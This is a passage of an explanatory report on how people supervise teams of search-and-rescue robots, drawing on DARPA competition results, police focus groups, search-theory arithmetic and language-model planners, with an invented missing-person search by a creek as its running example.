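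Showing the interpreted task before the robot moves catches many such errors. The screen might highlight the stretch of creek as far as the chosen bridge, name the robot and list the conditions: stay on the path, keep 10 metres away, call the supervisor. A supervisor who knows the area should spot the wrong bridge at a glance. The list matters as much as the map, because the map wouldn't show that a condition was missing. The check only works if someone reads it, so a stop order should have its own button and bypass the language model.

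Researchers have tested parts of this division of work. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes a language-model task manager that reassigns work when something changes. Its developers tried eight models on 22 written scenarios, including a fire rescue and lifting a stretcher, and report high success rates in simulations and in trials with real robots. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of describing a mission, free wording and a standard template. The paper covers nine missions, each run five times, and the system's developers judge it robust.

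These results are encouraging, and the models used, such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, are well behind those now available. But nine missions are very few, and the second system's developers knew of no standard set of long, multi-step missions for comparing such systems. A commander at ten at night will probably give incomplete orders most of the time, and planning from such orders in unstructured places is a separate research problem. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) cites a planner called SPINE that addresses it.

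### The Triage Challenge, 2025 and 2026

The best recent field tests of divided work come from another DARPA competition, in which robots and drones find casualties in staged disasters and assess their injuries. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes tests in fog and dust with 20 casualties, a mix of volunteers and realistic manikins. Some were partly hidden under debris or inside vehicles.

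A University of Pennsylvania team divided the work in almost the opposite way to CSIRO. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that located people from above and wheeled robots that then examined them. A person told each robot when it was in the right position to measure a casualty's heart and breathing rates, and software on the robot produced the medical assessment. The team left driving to casualties without human help for future work.

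The automated judgement was the weak part here. On the team's own test images, the best of three methods for detecting severe bleeding gave the right yes-or-no answer only 50.5% of the time. A heart-rate program used in the first year tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate. Those readings are normal, so a medic looking at the screen would have had little reason to doubt them.

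The DARPA Triage Challenge final took place in November 2026 at a disaster training site in Texas. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams first had to pass tests in which their systems located and assessed casualties fully autonomously. Those that qualified worked alongside medics. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the last scenario was a tornado strike on an open-air market, with 54 simulated casualties. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million prize with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. According to Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*, the team's plan for real emergencies is that an operator launches the drones and a map shows each person the drones identify.

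The final is good evidence that mixed teams of people and machines can work in a realistic setting, but its scoring makes it hard to conclude how much control people should keep. A team earned a 15-point bonus if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of a scenario, so a team close to that threshold had a reason to leave a robot alone even when a person could have helped it. The other points depended on how quickly and accurately the team found, assessed, treated and evacuated casualties, and none depended on whether a medic could overrule a machine.

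## What robots should report, and when

A supervisor who leaves the driving to software depends on the robots' reports, but reading too many of them takes up the time that supervision was meant to save. Most of the evidence on how much robots should report comes from engineers on DARPA Subterranean Challenge teams describing their own systems.

### Two reports from the creek

At 10:20 p.m., the creek robot reaches the footbridge at the end of its route. It could report only "route complete". The table shows what a full report might contain, with invented details.

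| Field | What the robot sends | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Task state | Route finished | Is the robot free for another task? |
| Position | At the footbridge, accurate to 4 metres | Where should an officer go to meet it? |
| Ground covered | Right bank 95% seen; left bank 40%, mostly through bushes | Does the creek need another search? |
| Candidate finding | Pale shape under a bush, with image and location | Should someone go and look now? |
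| Faults | Mud on the left camera since 10:08 | How far can the commander trust the coverage figure? |
| Battery | 25 minutes of driving left | Which task can the robot finish? |
| Link quality | No contact from 10:09 to 10:19 | Will the robot be reachable if it goes back? |
| Time of observation | Shape photographed at 10:11 | Could the man have moved since? |
| Request for help | Person needed to check the shape | What does the supervisor have to do? |

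"Route complete" is accurate, but it would lead the commander to stop searching an area where the man may be lying. With the full report, the commander would send an officer to the bush straight away and keep the left bank on the search list. The officer should know that the picture is nine minutes old, because a man walking at 1 metre per second could have gone more than 500 metres in that time.

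An error in position can waste as much effort as a false finding. In the competition's final, the University of Colorado-led team MARBLE, which came third, submitted 34 reports of objects. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, 18 scored, five described objects that were not there, and 11 named a real object but placed it more than 5 metres from its true location. An error of 5 metres matters less to an officer searching with a torch than it did in the scoring, unless it puts the man on the wrong bank.

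At an earlier event in a mine, MARBLE's supervisor had to correct the location of 8 of the team's 17 scoring finds, as Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Agent Autonomy*. The robots had started with a small error in their orientation, which causes a location error that grows with distance. An orientation error of one degree puts a robot's estimated location off by about 5 metres after 300 metres of travel. The supervisor could make the corrections because each report came with an image and the robot's map. Outdoors, satellite positioning prevents this build-up, although it can be several metres out under trees or between buildings.

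Coverage is harder to report than position. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes software that recorded which surfaces a robot's main cameras had seen from within 5 metres. If more than half of the surfaces within reach of its zoom camera were still unseen, the robot could stop and scan them.

A robot can have a surface in view without searching it properly. CERBERUS's lamps reached about 7 metres, so in the large cave section the cameras effectively missed anything farther away. A coverage figure for a creek at night should allow for darkness, leaves and mud on the lens, because the commander will use it to revise the odds for every other area.

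The supervisor doesn't need to see every field all the time. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had more than 30 sensor readings and statuses for each robot. According to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, the interface ranked them by how critical they were and showed the most important on the robot's status card. The card flashed red if the robot had fallen over, was low on battery or needed help. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that more detailed displays can make people more accurate but slower. That is a reason to put the request for help and the picture of the shape at the top, and to keep the battery reading one tap away until it matters.

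### Three ways to time a report

A robot can report at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. Each MARBLE robot broadcast a small message every second with its position, current goal and findings. This basic data took less than a kilobyte per second. The message also repeated the latest data from neighbouring robots, so a robot deep underground could reach the base through another one. Each robot added its findings to a list, so a single message could deliver everything found so far. Regular messages like these need almost no attention if they only move a dot on a map.

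Maps and images use far more of the link. Ohradzansky and colleagues calculate that re-sending a 2-megabyte map every 10 seconds as it grew used about 360 megabytes over a typical one-hour mission. While a large map was in transit, reports of objects that took less than a kilobyte had to wait. In a police search, a map of the creek bed could delay a report of a possible man in the water. The researchers cut map traffic to about a hundredth by sending only the changes, and later gave urgent messages priority over maps. They report that changes to how the robots sent maps and images raised the success rate for image transmission from 30% to 100%.

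Event-triggered reporting saves bandwidth because a robot sends a message only when it has a finding, a fault or a finished task, but the messages demand attention in bursts. A robot that has been out of contact may deliver all its stored findings at once, perhaps while the commander is talking to a victim's family. CERBERUS's base station played a sound for each new detection, while MARBLE's screen flashed new reports in large white text and showed repeats in grey.

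Robots out of contact also need a rule for when a finding justifies going back. MARBLE's robots returned to radio range once they had three unreported finds, or after exploring for five minutes with one. In the final, the software counted a find as unreported until its image had also arrived. The return rule is reasonable for a backpack, which stays where it is. Five minutes is too long if the robot has found a confused man beside a creek, but a robot that leaves at once to report him may lose him. A second robot acting as a radio relay would let the first report him without leaving.

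With on-request reporting, robots keep detailed maps and images on board until the supervisor asks for them, so they use bandwidth only for what the supervisor wants to see. However, the supervisor has to wait for the answer and has to know what to ask. For example, supervisors won't ask about mud on a lens unless they already suspect a problem.

What a robot's silence means depends on when it is supposed to report. If it reports every second, a gap soon shows that either the robot or the link has failed, though not which. If it reports only events, silence may also mean that it is working properly and has found nothing. If it reports only on request, silence may just mean that nobody has asked.

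In the final, a CERBERUS robot stayed stuck for the rest of the run after its supervisor misread its silence. Two of the team's robots had got stuck when a new obstacle blocked their way. One was retracing its route within radio range, so the supervisor cancelled its retreat and sent it to explore somewhere else. The other was out of range, on its way to another part of the course. After it had tried for some time to get past, its software started a retreat along its route, but the obstacle blocked that way too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat, but he couldn't reach the robot and didn't realise that it was still working.

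An agreed return time might have helped the second robot, but more frequent messages would not have, because none could get through. CERBERUS's supervisor could give a robot a time budget for exploring beyond radio range, after which it was supposed to come back. If the display marks a robot as overdue when its budget runs out, the supervisor can at least send another robot or an officer to find out why. The display should also show the age of each robot's last known position, since the dot looks the same whether the position is two seconds or twenty minutes old.

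A police system probably needs a small regular message from each robot to show that it is working, immediate reports of findings and faults, and large maps and images sent on request or when the link has spare capacity.

### The wait when switching robots

CERBERUS won the competition, although its interface overloaded the supervisor. He used one program to command a selected robot and another to follow the overall map and review findings. Only the selected robot could send live images, which saved bandwidth and helped him concentrate on one robot at a time.

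When the supervisor selected a different robot, he often had to request its local map or sensor data and wait for the data to arrive before choosing a new goal. This could take several seconds when multiple robots shared the link. Tranzatto and colleagues call switching between robots the supervisor's main limitation. He also had to keep checking a second program for new findings, and they conclude that a single interface would have relieved some of the load.

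If a police supervisor checks each of three robots once a minute and waits five seconds each time, waiting takes up a quarter of the supervisor's time, not counting the time spent deciding where the robots should go.

The load also affected the search. CERBERUS's robots carried eight small radio relays that they could drop to extend the network, but the supervisor deployed only three. He deployed so few because the robots could work reliably out of contact and because he had no attention to spare for deciding where to put relays. Deploying more could have brought findings back sooner.

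The Colorado-led team had faced a similar problem as its fleet grew. Its engineers gave each robot its own display and added a main window showing all the robots on one merged map. Ohradzansky and colleagues say that these "seemingly small improvements" drastically reduced the supervisor's workload and gave a better view of the fleet and the mission. The robots sent map changes in the background, so much of the information had already arrived when the supervisor needed it.

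CoSTAR also moved its map, robot statuses and findings into one program. At an earlier event, its supervisor had spent more than half the time in a separate map program on a second computer. In the new interface, clicking a robot's card moved the map to that robot.

These accounts give the same remedy, but they are engineers' judgements after a competition, and none of the teams measured the supervisor's workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX. The final scores do not show whether the remedy works either. CERBERUS scored 23 points with two programs, while CoSTAR scored 13 with one, but some of CoSTAR's robots failed during the run. A better interface probably helps the supervisor, but how much a team finds also depends on many other things.

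### Filtering findings before a person sees them

Software that looks for people or objects in video gives each candidate a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. A low threshold catches more real clues but produces more false alarms. Robinson and colleagues explain that CSIRO's team had to accept a high false-alarm rate because its detectors were less reliable in new places. Sending every candidate to the base would have overwhelmed the operator, so the robots tracked each detection's location on board, which greatly reduced the number of candidates they sent without raising the threshold.

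An invented example shows why this matters. A robot's software examines 500 views in an hour, and two of them contain a real clue. It recognises 90% of real clues and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other views:

Real clues reported: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

False alarms: 498 × 0.02 = about 10

Each robot sends the supervisor about 12 alerts an hour, of which about two are real. Real clues are so rare that most alerts are false even at a false-alarm rate of 2%. If each alert takes 45 seconds to check, one robot creates almost 9 minutes of review an hour, and four robots create about 35 minutes.

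Suppose the engineers raise the threshold, so that false alarms fall to 0.5% of views but the software recognises only 70% of real clues. Reviewing alerts from four robots then takes about 12 minutes an hour, but the commander never hears about between two and three of the eight real clues, instead of about one.

CoSTAR kept nearly every detection at first and filtered more strictly later. Lei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Early Recall, Late Precision*, divide the work into three stages, each with its own limit. Software on the robot discards enough false alarms for the remaining detections to fit the radio link. The base station then merges duplicates and cuts the list to a length that a person can review. Finally, the operator chooses which findings to submit. Lei and colleagues report that the system detected every object the robots encountered in the final.

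Robots can use a lower reporting threshold when the operator can review their findings faster. CoSTAR's old interface took about 90 seconds per finding because the operator had to zoom in on images, check the location in another program and type corrections. The new interface cut this to about 15 seconds. In the four-robot example, the operator would need more than an hour to review each hour's reports at 90 seconds per report, but about 12 minutes at 15 seconds.

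Onboard tracking can merge repeated alerts about the same object. If the ten false alarms in the example come from four objects, such as a garden statue that the robot passes repeatedly, merging the alerts for each object cuts the total from 12 to about 6. CERBERUS's software combined several sightings before reporting an object, then ignored that robot's later sightings of it.

This approach suited the competition because the objects did not move. A missing man moves, so a second sighting of him 50 metres farther on is new and urgent. He could also sit down beside a statue that the supervisor has already dismissed. Software for a police search would therefore have to send an update when a person moves, and let old rejections expire. If it required several consistent views before an alert, it could also miss him, because a robot may glimpse him only once between two parked cars.

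Even good filters remove things that a person would have noticed. MARBLE's supervisor scored five objects that the software had missed but he saw in the robots' video. He spotted four live and the fifth while reviewing saved images near the end. He had these images because the team found spare bandwidth during the final and added a low-priority feed of one compressed image per second from two of its robots. The team had also sent in only four robots so that one person could keep track of their data.

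### Summarising video for police

*Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that summarises video from several ground robots. The researchers, some of whom also ran the Virginia focus groups, began with 13,234 campus crime records and ten existing video collections. They then worked with five police professionals to choose 38 types of event that a robot might see, from shootings and medical emergencies to jaywalking and propped-open doors.

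The researchers then recorded 20 videos, ten by day and ten by night, totaling 470 minutes and featuring 22 student actors. They drove one robot remotely along ten routes on different days to imitate ten robots patrolling at once. Their software tracks people and vehicles in the video and passes the video to Gemini 2.0, a Google model that interprets video and text. For each event it detects, the system produces an image, a description, a reason for the alert and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

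| System | Alerts that were correct | Events found | Combined score (F1, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 47% | 66% | 0.519 |
| Gemini 2.0 without the additions | 70% | 36% | 0.453 |
| HolmesVAD, a specialised video model | 2% | 1% | 0.018 |

The new system found far more events than Gemini 2.0 alone, but more than half of its alerts were wrong. Zhou and colleagues chose this trade-off because a missed event could be dangerous. Gemini 2.0 is much less capable than current models, so a system built today should do better.

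The test was easier than a real search in that the events to be detected were much more common. About a third of the 30-second video segments contained one of the 38 kinds of event, whereas hardly any segments from a missing-person search would contain the man. The published figures imply that the system raised a false alarm on roughly a third of the ordinary segments, which would mean nearly 50 per robot per hour. A search for one man in a grey coat should produce fewer than a search for 38 kinds of event, but alerts could still pile up quickly.

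Nine police professionals tried the system on three tasks, such as finding a reported fight, and then discussed it in interviews. Six said they could dismiss many false alarms by glancing at the picture. If each glance takes five seconds, 50 false alarms take about four minutes, compared with about 37 minutes at 45 seconds each. One detective said a wrong alert could still save time because it took him straight to the clip.

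Six of the nine participants also welcomed the explanations, even imperfect ones, and all nine felt that using the system was less work than watching everything. This is useful evidence about what police want from a report, but the researchers did not measure workload or compare the system with the officers' usual methods. The participants worked with recorded video and were not supervising live robots at the same time.

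The confidence levels could also weaken human judgement, because a supervisor who learns to approve high-confidence alerts quickly would leave much of the decision to the software. One detective said he would check low-confidence alerts carefully and "rely more on the detection" when confidence was high. But the model assigns these levels itself, and the accuracy results do not show whether high-confidence alerts were right more often.

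Participants worried about both false alarms and missed events. One sergeant wanted a person to check alerts before they reached frontline officers. The system often missed events that were small, brief, poorly lit or near the edge of the picture, and a man lying beside a dark path could be missed for all four reasons. Officers treated the alerts as a place to start looking, so a commander should not assume an area is clear because there are no alerts.

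Privacy was the other main concern. Participants suggested requiring a case number before anyone could run a search, restricting access and auditing officers' use of the system. The system can search by clothing instead of faces, which helps if the man's wife remembers what he was wearing. One of the five professionals who helped design it also wanted robots to record less identifiable footage on routine patrols than in authorised investigations. A robot looking for one man still films everyone else on the sidewalk, so the department has to decide who may see that footage and how long to keep it.

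## How reports change the search plan

The creek robot's report at 10:20 p.m. matters only if it helps the commander decide where to send people and robots next. In each replanning cycle, commanders assign searches, hear the results and revise their priorities. The Virginia officers in the focus groups do this mainly from experience. Search theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of hunting submarines, has a formula for revising priorities, and the formula shows how badly one overconfident report can distort a plan.

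### How the Virginia officers plan

The officers told Zhou and colleagues that they begin with a profile of the missing person. Most of their urban cases involve children, older people with dementia or people with mental health conditions. They expect that children will usually stay in a small familiar area but head for water. They also expect that people with dementia may be "hiders", who turn up in backyards or small rooms, or "walkers", who keep to the sidewalks. Much of this comes from the handbook *Lost Person Behavior*, which officers across the five agencies use more than any software.

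They then adjust the profile to the individual. They rank the places the person often visits, talks about or has turned up in before. They also try to get a photograph or doorbell-camera footage, because witnesses confuse green with blue and purple with red.

The search starts from the last known point and any known direction of travel. A commander may send people to particular places (such as a pond or a favourite shop), divide the map into areas, or have teams follow linear features such as sidewalks and creeks. Officers rarely get exact routes. Instead, a team leader receives a zone and splits it among the searchers.

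After each round, the teams debrief. The commander may then move the assumed last known point, re-rank the likely places, redraw the search areas and reassign the teams. One detective described searching in rings, starting near the last known point and moving outwards as time passes and early theories fail.

Every step in updating the search plan depends on interpreting searches that find nobody. If a team walks the creek without finding anyone, the commander has to decide whether to rule it out, search it again or leave it for later. The officers have only the handbook and their own judgement to guide that decision.

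### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Bernard Koopman developed search theory for the US Navy during the Second World War, and Lawrence Stone later built it into a general method for planning searches. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review for the US National Search and Rescue Committee, lists what Stone's method requires: a map of where the missing person might be, a way to estimate how well each search would work, a limited amount of search effort, and the goal of using that effort to maximize the chance of success.

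The map gives each area a **probability of area** (P), the current probability that the person is there. A search of that area has a **probability of detection** (D), the probability that it would find the person if the person were there. The probability that the search finds the person is P × D.

Nobody can measure P. Planners estimate it, often by writing down several stories about what happened and weighting them. Suppose the wife of the man with dementia says that he used to walk by the creek every morning. The commander gives equal weight to two stories:

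- He is walking his old route, so there is an 80% chance that he is by the creek and a 20% chance that he is on the sidewalks leading to it.
- He is lost near home, so there is a 20% chance of the creek, 40% of the sidewalks and 40% of the backyards.

Averaging the two gives 0.5 for the creek, 0.3 for the sidewalks and 0.2 for the backyards. A robot then searches the creek and finds nothing.

The man could be at the creek and the robot could have missed him, which has a probability of P(1 − D). The probability that the robot finds nothing at all, wherever he is, is 1 − PD. The creek's new probability is therefore

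P(1 − D) / (1 − PD)

and every other area's old probability is divided by the same 1 − PD. With D = 0.6, the creek falls to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

| Probability of detection at the creek | Creek | Sidewalks | Backyards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

All three results come from the same event, in which a robot found nobody. If the search was poor (D below 0.4), the creek is still the best place to look. If D is above 0.4, the sidewalks come first, and above 0.6 the creek drops to last.

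Now suppose the robot's true probability of detection was 0.3, because it was dark and the bushes were thick, but the commander takes "route complete" to mean 0.9. The commander therefore puts the creek at 9% when it should be at 41%. The commander searches the sidewalks next, with D = 0.6, and again finds nothing. The creek should now be at 52%, more likely than the other two areas together, but the commander's map shows 14%, so the next team goes to the backyards. Nothing in the sidewalk search would have revealed the error.

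The empty search also changes the probabilities of the scenarios behind the map. With D = 0.6, the chance that he is walking his old route falls from 50% to about 37%. Planners who never revisit the scenarios risk "scenario lock", the land-search review's term for pursuing one scenario and ignoring other plausible ones.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* uses a simpler version of the update. It multiplies the searched area's probability by 1 − D and leaves the others unchanged, so a search with D = 75% lowers an area's probability from 60% to 15%. Both versions rank the areas in the same order. In the simpler one, the total no longer adds up to 100%, and the missing part is the chance that the search should have succeeded by now. If that figure reaches 90% and nobody has found the man, the searchers may be looking in the wrong place altogether.

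The version of the map that always adds up to 100% hides this warning unless it includes an entry for "somewhere else". If the commander starts with a 5% chance that he got on a bus, and teams then search everywhere else with D = 0.9 and don't find him, the chance that he took the bus rises to about 34%, which is high enough to justify calling the bus company.

### Estimating the probability of detection

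Koopman's formula for an irregular search is

D = 1 − exp(−coverage)

Coverage is the area a searcher effectively sweeps, divided by the area of the ground being searched. The area swept is the distance travelled times the sweep width, which measures how easy the target is to spot in those conditions. A searcher with a sweep width of 10 metres finds as many targets as someone who sees everything within 5 metres on either side and nothing beyond.

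If the creek strip is 400 metres long and 20 metres wide, and the robot drives it once with a sweep width of 10 metres, coverage is 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.5 and D is 0.39. A second pass raises coverage to 1 and D to 0.63. Two more passes raise coverage to 2 and D to 0.86, so each extra pass adds less. If darkness halves the sweep width, a single pass gives a D of only 0.22.

To derive the formula, the U.S. Coast Guard imagines cutting the searcher's path into many short pieces scattered at random over the area. Each piece has a small chance of passing the target, and the chance that all of them miss it shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer. The derivation assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and does not move, that the pieces of the path are independent of one another, and that the searcher always sees a target within the sweep width and never beyond it.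 (The formula still works for most realistic searchers who break the last assumption.)

*Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* recommends this curve for searchers on foot, because they go around obstacles and leave their paths to look behind things. Neat parallel sweeps can do better, with a 79% chance of detection at a coverage of 1 in the Coast Guard's standard model of visual search, although that model is too optimistic in poor conditions or for small targets.

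A robot following a creek path fits neither case well. It takes the same line each time with its camera at the same height, so a second pass may add much less than the formula predicts. A department would need to test its own robots by hiding volunteers or dummies and counting both finds and misses. The same review criticises early land-search experiments for skipping this kind of measurement and relating detection only to the spacing between searchers.

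A robot that records what its camera has seen gives a more direct estimate of D. The full report from the creek showed that the camera had covered 95% of the right bank and 40% of the left. Suppose an officer has checked the pale shape under the bush and found a plastic sheet, and that the robot's software recognises a person four times in five when the camera has covered the spot. Multiplying coverage by that rate gives a D of 0.76 for the right bank and 0.32 for the left. If the man was equally likely to be on either bank, the new probabilities are 8% for the right bank, 23% for the left, 41% for the sidewalks and 27% for the backyards.

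The sidewalks now have the highest probability, but the next officer may be more useful elsewhere. If ten minutes with a torch would search the left bank with D = 0.8, the chance of finding him there is 0.23 × 0.8, or about 19%. Ten minutes on the much longer sidewalks might achieve a D of 0.25, for a chance of about 10%, so the officer should go to the left bank.

### Two searches with the same blind spot

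When two searches of an area both find nothing, planners usually multiply the chances of a miss. If each search has D = 0.6, the chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the combined D is 0.84. This is correct only if the searches fail for unrelated reasons. Two robots of the same model, with the same camera height and software, will both miss a man lying behind a low wall. If both robots always miss the same things, the combined D is still 0.6. In the example, a commander who multiplied would give the creek a probability of 14% when it should be 29%.

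Stone faced this problem after an Air France flight crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009. Each of the plane's two flight recorders had a beacon designed to emit sound underwater. Two ships searched for the signals for 31 days and detected none. A year later, French investigators asked Stone's team to map where the wreck might be, and the team had to decide how much weight to give that result.

In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon in range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. If the beacons could only survive or fail together, the chance was 72%, and the team settled on 77%.

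Both beacons had apparently failed, and the wreck lay in water that the ships had covered thoroughly. The analysts had doubts and drew a second map that assumed the beacons never worked. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after a one-week search. Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have combined whether the beacons worked and where the wreck lay in a single calculation.

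The team also assumed a 70% chance that the surface search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, because aircraft had searched for almost six days before finding any debris, which seemed very unlikely. A police commander could make a similar allowance for a robot's report. If there is a 20% chance that the report is wrong, perhaps because of a position error, a claimed D of 0.9 becomes 0.72, and the creek's probability falls to 22% instead of 9%. This keeps the creek on the list with almost no extra effort.

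When robots relay their neighbours' messages, as MARBLE's did, the software may receive two copies of a report that a search found nothing. If it counts them as two searches, it will make the same mistake as it would with the two identical robots. Each report therefore needs its own identifier as well as the time of observation.

### Late reports and a person who walks

If the missing person stays in one place, the order in which reports arrive does not affect the map's final probabilities, because each update only multiplies and divides. A late report can still lead to poor decisions before it arrives. If the north-sidewalk robot finished at 10:05 but its report arrives at 10:20, the commander may already have sent an officer to search the same sidewalk.

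If the missing person is moving, the order of the reports matters. A robot may find the creek path empty at 10:11, but the man could have walked there from the sidewalk by 10:40. Suppose that every half hour he has a 10% chance of going to the creek if he is elsewhere, and a 20% chance of leaving if he is there. If a very good search leaves a 9% chance that he is at the creek, that chance rises to 16% after half an hour and 21% after an hour, even with no new reports.

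For a moving target, Stone and colleagues describe simulating thousands of possible paths instead of points. Each search that finds nothing lowers the probability of the paths that would have put the person in the searcher's view at that time. A report that arrives late can then be applied to the time of the observation. The main difficulty is predicting how the person moves. The Coast Guard has models of wind and current for people adrift at sea, but a confused person may turn around unpredictably.

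The U.S. Coast Guard warns that search patterns designed for still targets can have "disastrous effects" on the chance of success when the target moves. The Virginia officers revisit searched ground because a target may have moved there since the last search. Software that only lowers the probability of finding the target in an area after searching it would undervalue these repeat searches.

### Revising the plan too often

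If reports arrived fast enough, software could re-rank the areas every few seconds, but officers need time to hear the new plan, walk to the new area and work out where to start. If changing areas takes six minutes and the plan changes every ten, they spend 60% of the shift changing areas instead of searching. The problem is worse when areas have nearly equal probabilities. At D = 0.6, the creek and the backyards are tied, so a trivial report could put either one first and make two teams trade places.

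The debrief at the end of each round limits how often the plan changes. A reasonable rule for software is to leave a team where it is unless the expected gain clearly outweighs the time and effort of moving it. A probable sighting would justify moving the team immediately, but a 1% difference between two areas would not.

### What a proposed revision should contain

Zhou and colleagues recommend that each suggested change show what changed, what triggered it, with a link to the evidence, and what remains uncertain. For the left bank, a proposal might look like this:

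| Part of the proposal | What the commander sees at 10:25 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Change | Move one officer from the south sidewalk to the creek's left bank for 10 minutes |
| Evidence | Robot saw 40% of the left bank; mud on its left camera since 10:08 (image attached) |
| Uncertainty | He may have moved since the robot passed; the creek's high ranking depends on his wife's account of his walks |
| Cost | The south sidewalk goes unsearched until about 10:40 |

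The last row is an addition to their list. Without it, a proposal would show only the benefits of a change, and the commander would have to work out what the search loses, probably while talking on the radio.

They also want the reasons given in terms officers already use, such as rings, the last known point and linear features. "Most of the left bank is still unsearched" is easier to check than "0.23". The commander should also be able to edit the person's profile and see the ranking change. If his wife remembers at 10:30 that he stopped going to the creek after a fall last winter, correcting that one fact should lower both banks in the ranking at once.

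### Planners that revise the plan themselves

Several recent systems use language models to revise search plans. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a mission in plain language, a map that the robots keep updating and each robot's status. The model leaves some drones to sweep the whole area under a separate program and writes tasks for the other robots. Ordinary software checks that the tasks and places exist, then assigns the tasks to ground robots, with a penalty for reassignment so that robots don't swap tasks for marginal gains. The model replans when a task fails, when something relevant changes on the map or when all the robots have finished.

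The tests were all in simulation, with groups of people moving through a street grid while a fire spread. Over five runs, the system got 98% of the people to safety, against 89% for the best of the earlier methods tested. Replacing the short summary of the current situation with the full mission history lowered the figure to 83%. Replanning at fixed intervals, about a third as often, lengthened the average rescue by about an hour of simulated time.

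The simulation also reproduced the problem of overconfident reports. When a drone failed to see people from the air, it reported the place as "clear", which made the sweeping program less likely to send another drone there. The remedy was to give the model the age of each observation. In one comparison, the model without the ages treated the search as complete because the robots had seen every place once. It gave the drones other work, and they never found the last group. When the ages were included, they showed that the oldest observation was more than five hours old, and the model sent all three drones back to sweep.

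The model also wrote down its reasons. In one case, it cancelled an escort, citing newer observations that the people had left, and ordered a search nearby. That comes close to what Zhou and colleagues ask for. But no commander was there to read the reasons, and Mendoza and colleagues list human input during a mission as future work.

*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) describes a system that takes instructions during the mission. A language model turns an operator's words into priorities and hazards, and software trained by trial and error chooses a strategy for two drones and two ground robots. In a two-dimensional simulation, the team rescued 88% to 92% of victims, compared with 65% to 70% for a similar system without the language model.

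The robots changed strategy promptly after about 70% of the operator's corrections, compared with about 50% without the language model. This falls short of the immediate adaptation to human input that the paper describes, and a commander would be right to worry about the other 30%. The robots can also produce summaries and ask for clarification, but the tests did not measure whether those helped anyone judge a plan.

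In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), people reviewed the system's plans. When they flagged a problem and gave a short correction, the system replanned successfully in 97% of cases. This is encouraging evidence that software can use corrections, but the figure excludes bad plans the operators missed.

### A workable plan or the best one

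A commander might reasonably object that there is no time for this in a missing-person search. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a single "optimal" route is rarely much use to police, citing research showing that incident commanders often choose a timely, workable option rather than look exhaustively for the best one.

The mathematics partly supports the commander. Standard methods for finding the best plan assume that searchers can move anywhere instantly and without effort. Finding the best path that searchers could actually follow is so hard that the land-search review sets the problem aside. The best plan also depends on the map it starts from, and the numbers on that map are people's estimates. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) separates the chance of success that planners calculate from the true one. It proves that, for a target that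 stays still, the true chance approaches certainty as search time becomes infinite, but a real search has limited time.

Search theory has had real successes. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* describes searches that found a lost hydrogen bomb and the submarine *Scorpion*, which lay within 260 yards of the most likely spot on the map. But those objects were on the seabed and would stay there however long the search took. The review's more modest advice for land searches accepts a large first effort after only a quick look at the evidence, as long as someone then plans the next round properly, away from the noise. It suggests that in a few publicised cases, people died partly because no one did this planning.

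That seems a sensible compromise for police, and it doesn't require precise numbers. In the creek example, the ranking changes only when D passes 0.4 or 0.6. Searchers could rate each search as poor, fair or good, and software could treat those ratings as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The commander would get a usable order of priorities in seconds, provided that robots report a poor search when, for example, there is mud on the lens.

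## When a supervisor should intervene

At 10:30 p.m. the creek robot stops at a fallen branch on the left bank. The supervisor can steer it around the branch, send it somewhere else, or leave it to find its own way. An intervention is any action by a person that changes what an autonomous robot is doing, such as moving a waypoint, but not checking a picture. Researchers from CSIRO and Monash University have measured how much interventions help, first with expert operators in the field and then with less experienced people.

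### Sixteen field missions

Robinson and colleagues first examined the logs of four one-hour runs from CSIRO's cave test in Queensland. The team scored 16 of the 44 objects, including two that the operator found by studying the map. Operators drove robots by hand for 8.65 minutes of the four hours (3.6%), mostly to get them into new areas. The researchers credit the operators' directions with two extra finds, but it's impossible to tell from the logs what the robots would have found without those directions.

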